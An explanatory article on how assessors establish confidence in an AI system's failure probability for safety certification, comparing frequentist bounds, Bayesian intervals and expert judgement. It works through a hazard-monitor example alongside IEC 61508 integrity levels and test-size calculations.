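# Confidence in an AI system's accuracy: statistical bounds, Bayesian intervals and expert judgement in safety certification

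## What does it mean to be confident in an AI system's accuracy?

In safety certification, a regulator or independent assessor decides whether a system may do a job in which its mistakes could injure people. For an AI system, that decision rests partly on two numbers. The performance target is the highest probability of failure, or equivalently the lowest accuracy, that the assessor will accept. The confidence level is how sure the assessor must be that the system meets that target. Together they make a confidence target, such as "at most one failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence".

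Assessors support claims about an AI system's accuracy with frequentist statistics, Bayesian statistics and expert judgement. People who use these methods all say they are "95% confident", but they mean different things by it.

### Measured accuracy and failure probability

A system's measured accuracy, the share of test cases it got right, describes its past performance. A certifier needs to know how it will perform in future, and in particular its failure probability, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand in real use. A demand is one occasion on which the system must give the right output, for example by classifying an image or detecting an obstacle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), one of several works to use this definition of failure probability, treats it as the share of wrong responses in an infinite sequence of inputs that arrive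 as they do in operation. Nobody can observe an infinite sequence, so assessors have to infer the failure probability from a finite test.

For a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible demands:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The probabilities P(x) make up the operational distribution, which is the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. The same software can therefore have different failure probabilities at different sites. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an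 accuracy of 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. The example assumes that photographs taken at random in Germany would show 571 cats for every 429 dogs, and on that mix the accuracy is about 90.7%.

Frequency of use also explains why a tally of known faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Many AI benchmarks similarly consist of difficult cases chosen to expose weaknesses, and scores on them don't show how often such cases come up.

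The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *New Report* makes a related distinction for language models between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Even generalized accuracy can fall short of what a certifier needs, since the mix of questions in the wider set may not match the mix that real users ask.

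Certifiers care about real use because that is where harm happens. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the hazards a system may pose all lie in its environment, so it makes sense to discuss its safety only in relation to that environment. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane intended for a specific context.

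### Misses and false alarms

Counting failures requires first defining them. A system that raises alarms can fail by giving no signal when a hazard is present (a false negative, or miss) or by signalling when there is no hazard (a false positive, or false alarm).

Designers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, a monitor that always signals a stop misses no dangers but is useless. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured this trade-off by adding simulated robots to video of real pedestrians. The robots had to stop when a person came too close. In one scene, a rule that used the full distance along the ground missed 56.7% of the dangers, and 64.5% of its stops were necessary. A more cautious rule, which used only sideways distance, missed 38.8% of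 the dangers, but only 17.4% of its stops were necessary.

Overall accuracy counts missed hazards and false alarms together, so when hazards are rare it can hide the misses almost completely. Suppose a monitor is used in 100,000 situations, of which 100 are hazardous, and never signals. It misses every hazard but is right 99,900 times, an accuracy of 99.9%. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) warns that models predicting injury severity in automated vehicle crashes can show the same effect, reaching high accuracy on the dominant class while failing to identify rare, safety-critical ones.

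*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. The monitor's accuracy is 99.992%, but the share of hazards it missed depends on how many there were. It would have missed 1 in 10,000 if there were 20,000 hazards, and 1 in 10 if there were 20. Salako and Muhammad also found that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures, and not how many were false alarms or misses, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even with a method designed to be cautious. This problem arose only when the log contained failures.

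A usable performance target has to specify which misses it covers, because even a separate count of misses doesn't show which objects were missed or how serious each miss was. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) concerns a system that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, where a false alarm causes a needless vibration and a miss means that the user walks into something. People and cars make up 36.2% of the obstacles in its test set, so a detector can find a large share of all obstacles and still miss every fire hydrant. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that, for an automated car, missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the vehicle.

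### A monitor and 3,000 hazards

For example, an AI monitor might watch the area around a machine and have to signal a stop whenever a hazard appears. Each hazard counts as one demand, and missing it counts as a failure. False alarms would need a separate target and are not considered here. The certifier will accept a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 and wants 95% confidence that the monitor achieves it. That limit would normally depend on how much harm a miss could do and how often hazards arise. The developer tests the monitor on 3,000 hazards, which are assumed for now to be independent and representative of the operational distribution.

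- **Case A:** the monitor detects all 3,000 hazards.
- **Case B:** the monitor detects 2,999 and misses one.

The measured miss rate is zero in case A and 1 in 3,000 in case B, both below the target. Neither result alone is enough to establish that the monitor meets the target. A monitor with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 can pass a test by luck, and a better monitor can fail one through bad luck.

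Whether the monitor misses a hazard is partly a matter of chance, even if the monitor is a fixed program that always treats the same input in the same way. Zhao gives two separate reasons: nobody knows which hazards will turn up, or exactly which ones the monitor would miss. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, makes a similar distinction between variability, which is real variation in the world, and uncertainty, which is a limit on somebody's knowledge. Further research can change uncertainty but not variability. If the monitor's true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, it will go on missing about 1 hazard in 1,000 however long anyone studies it, unless somebody alters the monitor or its surroundings. A longer test can give the assessor a better idea of whether the figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. The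 confidence level concerns the assessor's doubt about whether the monitor fails more often than the performance target allows.

### Three meanings of "95% confident"

A frequentist statistician treats the 95% as a property of the procedure that produces the bound. Before the test, the assessor fixes a rule that turns any possible result into an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. If assessors repeated the test many times with fresh samples of hazards, the bound would lie at or above the true failure probability in at least 95% of the repeats, whatever that probability was. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, for a test without failures, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the failure rate were above the bound. The failure probability is fixed but unknown, and the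 randomness comes from which hazards the test happens to contain.

A Bayesian statistician attaches a probability to the claim about the monitor itself. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure probability before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to give the posterior, which describes what they should believe afterwards. Being 95% confident then means that the posterior gives a 95% probability that the monitor's failure probability is at or below 1 in 1,000. A credible interval is a range that contains the failure probability with a stated posterior probability. Most people probably understand "95% confident" this way, but the number depends on the prior, so two assessors with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same 3,000 hazards.

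An expert may also state a degree of belief. Engineers who have studied the monitor's design and know the record of similar devices might say they are 95% sure it meets the target, without calculating anything from a test. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) traces the theory of probability as personal belief back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Such a judgement can supply the prior for a Bayesian calculation or inform a decision directly. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events occur. The same article reports studies in which perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. Practitioners have therefore developed structured elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities.

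Zhao and colleagues write that the frequentist and Bayesian notions have "radically different meanings", though people make decisions on either. The usual mistake is to read a frequentist 95% as a Bayesian one. Suppose 1,000 different monitors come up for certification, of which 900 have a failure probability just above the target and 100 almost never fail. The assessor applies a 95% rule under which a monitor just above the target has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 45 of the 900 pass, and so do all 100 of the good ones. The assessor has wrongly passed a monitor in 45 of the 1,000 tests, which is within the 5% that the rule allows. But 45 of the 145 certified monitors, or 31%, do not meet the target, so a buyer who picks a certified monitor at random has a 69% chance of getting one that does.

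If the proportions were reversed, with 900 good monitors and 100 poor ones, a monitor certified under the same rule would have a more than 99% probability of being good enough. This probability also depends on the mix of monitors tested, so it cannot be the rule's 95%. A prior can describe that mix. The frequentist guarantee doesn't use a prior, so it holds for any mix.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the mistake the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, had already ruled it out. He asked whether the true value lies between the calculated limits with the stated probability once the sample is drawn, and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

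The warning has had little effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying inside it. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, so the 2% figure may exaggerate the confusion. Still, the review's roughly 12 studies of confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total, consistently found that people had trouble interpreting the intervals, and senior people did not consistently do better than junior ones.

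## How are a performance target and a confidence level chosen?

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the performance target and the confidence level as separate judgements. They assign the target to reliability analysis and the confidence level to expert judgement and related techniques. An assessor can be very sure that a system meets a lax target but only moderately sure that it meets a strict one.

### Working back from a tolerable accident rate

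Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries usually start from the accident. They settle how often it may happen and work back to how often each part of the system may fail. For the hazard monitor the sum is short:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{\text{tolerable injuries per year}}{\text{hazards per year} \times \text{chance that a miss injures someone}}$$

Suppose the certifier will tolerate one injury per machine in 10,000 years, a hazard arises once a year, and one miss in ten injures someone. The limit on the miss rate is then 0.0001 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.001, which is the 1 in 1,000 assumed so far. If hazards arose ten times a year, the limit would drop to 1 in 10,000 for the same tolerable injury rate.

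Dividing a system's allowed failure probability among its parts usually takes several steps. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* gives an example for an aircraft system in which a neural network detects No Entry signs during taxiing, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The pilots are already watching for the signs, so a failed warning counts as "minor", and US aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, gives missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight meets two such signs, so the paper halves the budget to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

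The last step goes from the sign to the single image. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If q is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} q^i (1-q)^{12-i}$$

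This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when q is about 12.4%. The paper sets the requirement at 10%, where the formula gives about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The network therefore has to find the sign in only nine images out of ten, even though the limit on the warning system is strict.

The relaxed figure of 10% per image depends heavily on the assumption that the images are independent. The 12 images show the same sign moments apart, so glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network finds a given sign in all 12 images or in none, and a 10% miss rate per image means missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. The paper concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody relies on it when checking that the system meets them. That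 defence works only if the assessor also tests the 2 in 10,000 limit directly, on realistic image sequences, because a network could meet the 10% requirement and still miss far too many signs.

The first step matters just as much, because if crews came to rely on the warning and stopped looking for signs themselves, a missed sign might no longer count as minor, and the whole budget would shrink. At the other end of the aviation scale, flight control functions are limited to one failure in a billion hours.

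### Parity with people, and published classes

Where a person or an older system already does the job, the certifier can require the AI system to do it at least as well. This avoids an argument about what failure probability is tolerable, but someone has to measure the existing failure probability on the same mix of demands the AI system will face. The resulting target can also be lax. If human attendants miss 1 hazard in 200, matching them would allow the monitor five times as many misses as the 1-in-1,000 limit.

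The public may not accept an AI system that is only as safe as a human. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver starts. They also warn that AI can replicate a minor risk on such a scale that it becomes intolerable. A certifier who sets a target relative to human performance therefore has to choose how much better than a human the system must be, and justify that choice as thoroughly as an absolute limit.

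A third approach is to look up the target in a standard. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A risk analysis determines which level a function needs, and the level sets the allowed range for its probability of dangerous failure. The standard gives this range as a probability per demand for functions needed no more than about once a year, and as a rate per hour for those needed more often.

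| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for busier functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

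With one hazard a year, the monitor's target of 1 in 1,000 lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But the bands apply to the whole safety function, including the camera and the brake that stops the machine, so the AI component can use only part of the allowance. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, point out that the standard rejects quantified reliability for software in one part but discusses statistical testing of software in two others.

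### Choosing the confidence level

The choice of confidence level can decide whether a system passes. With a frequentist bound and a target of at most 1 miss in 1,000 hazards, the monitor passes at 70% confidence in both case A (no misses in 3,000 hazards) and case B (one miss in 3,000). At 95% it passes only in case A, and at 99% it fails in both.

Many assessors follow convention and use a confidence level of 95% or 99%. A conventional level makes certificates comparable and stops developers from picking a convenient level after seeing the results. But it is set without regard to what the system does or whom it might hurt.

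IEC 61508 offers several conventional levels. Bloomfield and colleagues list those in the first edition, which dates from 1998:

- **70%:** the minimum confidence for data on hardware failure rates, and for claims based on operating history (Part 2).
- **95% and 99%:** worked examples for claims based on operating experience (Part 7).
- **95% and 99.9%:** examples of low and high effectiveness respectively, in a table in Part 2.

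None of these figures is a required confidence in the SIL itself, which the standard does not explicitly set. The current edition is the second, from 2010. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* reproduces that edition's table for operating experience, which still has a 95% column. exida's *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H* quotes a passage on hardware data that gives a 90% confidence interval as an example of how to express uncertainty. The 70% and 99.9% figures have first-edition clause numbers, so a certifier should check them in the current text before citing them.

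Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 1 clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex that contains the operating-experience figures.

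Another option is to require more confidence where a failure would be more severe. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that people seem to expect stronger evidence for higher SILs, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that the confidence needed typically varies by orders of magnitude between everyday systems and those that could do significant harm. The taxiing example follows this approach, allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance that the network's measured error differs from its true error by more than a set tolerance. That figure was chosen to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, and it requires a test of more than 26,000 independent images.

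Grading may look like counting severity twice, since a severe hazard already has a stricter target. The justification is that a wrong approval costs more when the hazard is severe, and a certifier can turn that reasoning into a number. Let C be the probability that the monitor meets its target. Approving it risks the cost of a wrong approval, with probability 1 − C. Rejecting it risks the cost of a wrong rejection, with probability C. Approval has the lower expected cost when

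$$C > \frac{\text{cost of wrong approval}}{\text{cost of wrong approval} + \text{cost of wrong rejection}}$$

If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 95%. A ratio of 99 gives 99%, and a ratio of 999 gives 99.9%. A 70% threshold implies a ratio of only about 2.3, which is hard to believe for a machine that can injure people. But a wrong rejection may also hurt people if the monitor would have replaced a less reliable arrangement, which stays in use while the developer gathers more evidence.

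In the formula, C is the Bayesian probability that this particular monitor meets the target, so a frequentist 95% cannot simply replace it. The formula also treats all wrong approvals as equally harmful. A 5% chance that the failure probability is 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 does little harm, but a 5% chance that the monitor misses every hazard means at least a 5% chance that it will miss the next one.

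Under the principle "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP), a developer would not aim for a fixed confidence level, but would continue testing and analysis until the cost of gaining more confidence was too high for the benefit. ACARP applies to doubt the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), under which an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A study group on computers in the UK nuclear industry, two of whose members co-wrote *Confidence*, recommended ACARP in 1998, but nine years later it was still only a recommendation.

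In case A, about 1,600 more hazards without a miss would raise confidence from 95% to 99%. If the developer can stage them cheaply, ACARP is a reason to do so, even though the monitor has already passed at 95%. But developers could also use the principle to excuse weak evidence wherever testing is expensive. The principle makes more sense as a reason to go beyond a fixed minimum than as a replacement for one.

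### Why doubt lowers the level an assessor can claim

Bloomfield and colleagues use a simple model to show how an assessor's doubt affects the failure probability itself. The assessor is unsure of the failure probability, and the model describes that belief with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the failure probability follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The most likely value (the mode) and the average (the mean) are then

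$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}} = e^{3\sigma^2/2}$$

With no doubt at all, σ is zero and the two coincide. As doubt grows, the mean rises above the mode. Bloomfield and colleagues hold the mode at 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band on a logarithmic scale, and vary σ. Their formulas give these values:

| Confidence in SIL 2 or better | σ | Mean failure probability | Band of the mean |
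|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.44 | 0.0040 | SIL 2 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.0047 | SIL 2 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.0092 | SIL 2 |
| 67% | 0.90 | 0.0100 | boundary |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.018 | SIL 1 |

When confidence is below about 67%, the mean falls in SIL 1, even though the assessor still thinks 0.003 is the most likely value. The 70% level in the first edition of IEC 61508 would leave almost no margin.

The mean matters because it is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand. Over 1,000 demands, an assessor who is 95% confident of SIL 2 should expect about five failures, and one who is 50% confident should expect about 18.

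Greater doubt raises the mean failure probability because the distribution is skewed. A failure probability cannot fall below zero, but it can be many times higher than the assessor's best guess. If an assessor guesses 0.003 and then decides that this is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the two possible values are 0.0003 and 0.03. Their average is about 0.015, five times the original guess, because the lower value is only 0.0027 below the guess while the higher one is 0.027 above it. If the possible values were instead spread equally far above and below the guess, greater doubt would leave the mean unchanged.

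The argument therefore depends on whether real assessors' doubts are skewed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that reactor safety studies often use lognormal distributions, and they got similar results with a gamma distribution, which is also skewed. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function over four rounds that included extra information and discussion. Three doubters gave the system a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident of SIL 2 or better, yet the resulting failure probability was 0.01, at the edge of SIL 1. The lognormal model with a mode of 0.003 gives only about 0.005 at that confidence, so the experts' judgements may have had an even heavier tail. The experiment makes skewed doubt plausible, but it involved only 12 people and one system, so it cannot establish how skewed doubt usually is.

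The model supports safety assessors' existing habit of treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. When confidence in SIL 2 is only 67%, confidence in SIL 1 or better is 99.9%, so the weaker claim is far easier to defend. Assessors at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, similarly weakened the reliability claim for the protection software tenfold because they had doubts about how the developers had produced it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dropping two levels when a case rests mainly on compliance with a development process and on expert opinion.

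A developer who doesn't want to lose a level can try to remove the tail by testing, which works well because a very unreliable system soon fails. A monitor that missed 1 hazard in 100 would have less than one chance in a trillion of detecting 3,000 in a row. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that an assessor could award a provisional SIL and raise it after a period of successful operation, as long as the risk analysis accounts for the greater risk in the meantime.

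### Who sets the numbers, and when

A developer who sets the target after the test can fit it to the result. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the target before testing. They argue that the EU AI Act and other major frameworks require developers to manage risk without stating what failure rate is acceptable. In the first stage of their scheme, the authority publishes an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, which is the range of variation, such as noise or glare, over which the system must work. In the second stage, the developer tests the system, which passes if an upper bound on its failure probability is within the limit. The confidence level is not one of the authority's two parameters, but it would be wise to set it in advance too, since the monitor in case B fails at 95% confidence but passes at 70%.

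The proposed testing method is weaker than the argument for setting limits first. It takes an input the network classifies correctly, generates random variations within the domain, and records for each one the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, directly or after a transformation, the method uses the normal curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross the failure threshold. It then averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

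The normal curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the extreme tail. Levy and Perl report that when language models face random typing errors, the scores often fail a test of normality. In one such case the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, though Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than the limit in their worked example, which allows an emergency braking system one failure in a billion operating hours. The example illustrates the procedure and does not include tests of a real braking system.

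When the scores are not normal, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until they are, and marking the rest as uncertified. This conflicts with the first stage, because the authority chose the domain to reflect real use and the developer would be shrinking it to suit the statistics. The other fallback, an exhaustive count, is impractical for large networks. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the inequality behind their sampling margin is very conservative, so developers may have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires more than two billion billion inputs. These problems don't affect the first stage, which an authority could combine with a different test.

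It is less clear that a public authority should decide alone. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that includes who bears the risks and who benefits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts opposed leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). One of their strongest points of agreement was that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

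The survey's respondents had no clear favourite among the ways of justifying a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) scored almost the same. Respondents were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from everyday risks such as driving (−0.02). The survey was about advanced, general-purpose AI, and many of those invited came from a network of policy experts, so it is only indirect evidence about industrial safety devices. But the conflict of interest is at least as clear for the hazard monitor. Its developer benefits from a lax target and a low confidence level, while the people who work beside the machine suffer the injuries. That is a good reason to consult those workers before the test begins.

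## How does a frequentist bound work, and how much testing does it need?

An assessor finds an upper confidence bound by asking how unreliable the monitor could be and still do this well in the test by luck. The 95% bound is the failure probability at which a result this good or better would occur in only 5% of tests. Any higher failure probability would make such a result even rarer.

### A test without a miss

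Suppose the monitor misses each hazard with probability p, independently of the others. It detects one hazard with probability 1 − p, and all n hazards with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the 3,000 hazards of case A, the bound is 0.000998. That is just below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the monitor passes. Solving the same equation for n gives the smallest test that can support the claim:

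$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

The developer therefore needs 2,995 hazards without a miss, and case A had five to spare.

ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

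A more sophisticated frequentist test would still need at least 2,995 hazards. With fewer, a monitor just over the limit would have more than a 5% chance of a clean record, so an assessor who approved every monitor with a clean record would wrongly approve this one too often. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detection for vehicles, applies this minimum to every test that is valid for any distribution of the data and that never treats fewer errors as weaker evidence.

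### A test with one or more misses

Clopper and Pearson extended the same reasoning to tests with failures in 1934. If the monitor missed k hazards, the assessor looks for the failure probability at which k or fewer misses would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

With k = 0, this is the equation for a clean test. For other values of k there is no simple solution, but GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, give the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can compute. They use it to decide whether to accept control software from a supplier who won't reveal how it works.

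In case B the equation has two terms, one for no misses and one for a single miss:

$$(1-p)^{3000} + 3000\,p\,(1-p)^{2999} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 0.00158, so the monitor does not pass. It missed only 1 hazard in 3,000, but a monitor with a true failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000 would do at least that well in about 6% of such tests. To pass with one miss, the developer would have needed to test it on 4,742 hazards.

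| Misses in the test | Hazards needed at 95% | Hazards needed at 99% | Measured miss rate that just passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 6,640 | 0.21 in 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 8,400 | 0.32 in 1,000 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 10,040 | 0.39 in 1,000 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | about 20,140 | 0.59 in 1,000 |

The last column gets closer to 1 in 1,000 as the test grows, because a longer test leaves less room for luck.

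The usual large-sample interval, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses, gives the wrong verdict here. For rare failures, it is the measured rate p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂/n). In case A the interval has no width, as if 3,000 detections proved that the monitor never misses. In case B its upper end, with the usual multiple of 1.96, is about 0.00099, so the monitor would pass. The formula assumes that the number of failures roughly follows a normal curve, which requires a good number of failures as well as a large test. GS and colleagues reject such approximate intervals for safety work because these intervals "severely under-cover" when the failure probability is near zero, meaning that they contain the true value less often than they should.

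### What the 95% covers

If many assessors tested the same monitor, at most 5% of them would get a bound below its true failure probability. The share is often smaller, because misses come in whole numbers. If the true failure probability is 0.9 in 1,000, for example, even a test of 3,000 cases with no misses gives a bound of 0.998 in 1,000, so a test of that size can never give a bound that is too low. The Clopper-Pearson bound is therefore somewhat cautious, and a developer needs extra testing to make up for it.

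The bound is an upper confidence limit on the monitor's failure rate, not an estimate of that rate. A monitor that sometimes misses things but happened to miss nothing in the test would get the same 0.000998 as one that never misses. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that this particular monitor meets the target, because calculating that requires a prior. Specialists blur this distinction too. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property.

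The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which hazards the tests happened to include, not for tests that depend on one another or differ from real use.

### Good monitors that fail the test

An assessor can wrongly approve a monitor that misses too many hazards or wrongly reject one that meets the target. The confidence level limits only the first mistake. The chance of the second depends on how much better the monitor is than the target, and wrongful rejection is very common when the test uses 3,000 hazards and allows no misses.

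| True failure probability | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 5% | 95% |
| 0.9 in 1,000 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.1 in 1,000 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.01 in 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

A monitor 10% better than the limit fails the test 93% of the time, and one twice as good still fails nearly four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor has to be about 58 times better than the limit.

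Only more testing can reduce both mistakes together. If the assessor plans for 17,000 hazards and allows up to ten misses, a monitor right at the limit still passes only about 5% of the time, but one that misses hazards half as often passes about 76% of the time instead of 22%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests planning for a system with about half the permitted failure probability, which for the hazard monitor means testing more than five times as many hazards.

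A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is unsafe. The result in case B is what one would expect from a monitor that misses 1 hazard in 3,000, a third of the rate the certifier allows. But the developer has not ruled out a miss rate of 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the limit.

### The demand table in IEC 61508-7

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 covers judging existing software by its operating record. Its table lists how many failure-free demands support each safety integrity level (SIL). The table uses the rule of three, under which software needs about 3 × 10^x demands without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below 1 in 10^x. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6 × 10^x.

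Two versions of the table are in circulation, and their counts differ by a factor of ten. Ladkin and Littlewood work from the highest failure probability each SIL permits. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the standard's own table, whose counts correspond to the lowest failure probability in each SIL's band.

| SIL | Ladkin and Littlewood: 95% / 99% | Standard's table, from Daniels and Tudor: 95% / 99% |
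|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 46 | 300 / 460 |
| 2 | 300 / 460 | 3,000 / 4,600 |
| 3 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 30,000 / 46,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 |

The 3,000 clean demands in case A would support SIL 3 on the first reading but only SIL 2 on the second. Both calculations are correct. The smaller count is enough to show that the software falls within the band or does better, and the larger one adds a tenfold margin. A certifier should ask which version a developer used.

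Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety integrity level (SIL). They require that the chance of failure stay constant, that the software start each demand from a known state with nothing left over from the last one, and that future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the record.

They insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. For example, some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The operating record won't include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail there, however long it has run without failure before.

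Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost every use of the table, since no two periods of use are exactly alike. A certifier can sometimes bound the difference instead. If at most 1 demand in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the record, and the rest follow the old distribution, the unfamiliar demands can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. But that figure is hard to know for inputs that nobody has thought of.

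The operational distribution can have any shape, because the calculation depends only on the probability that a demand drawn from it leads to a failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, corrects a reliability expert who had claimed that the table works only if every input is equally likely.

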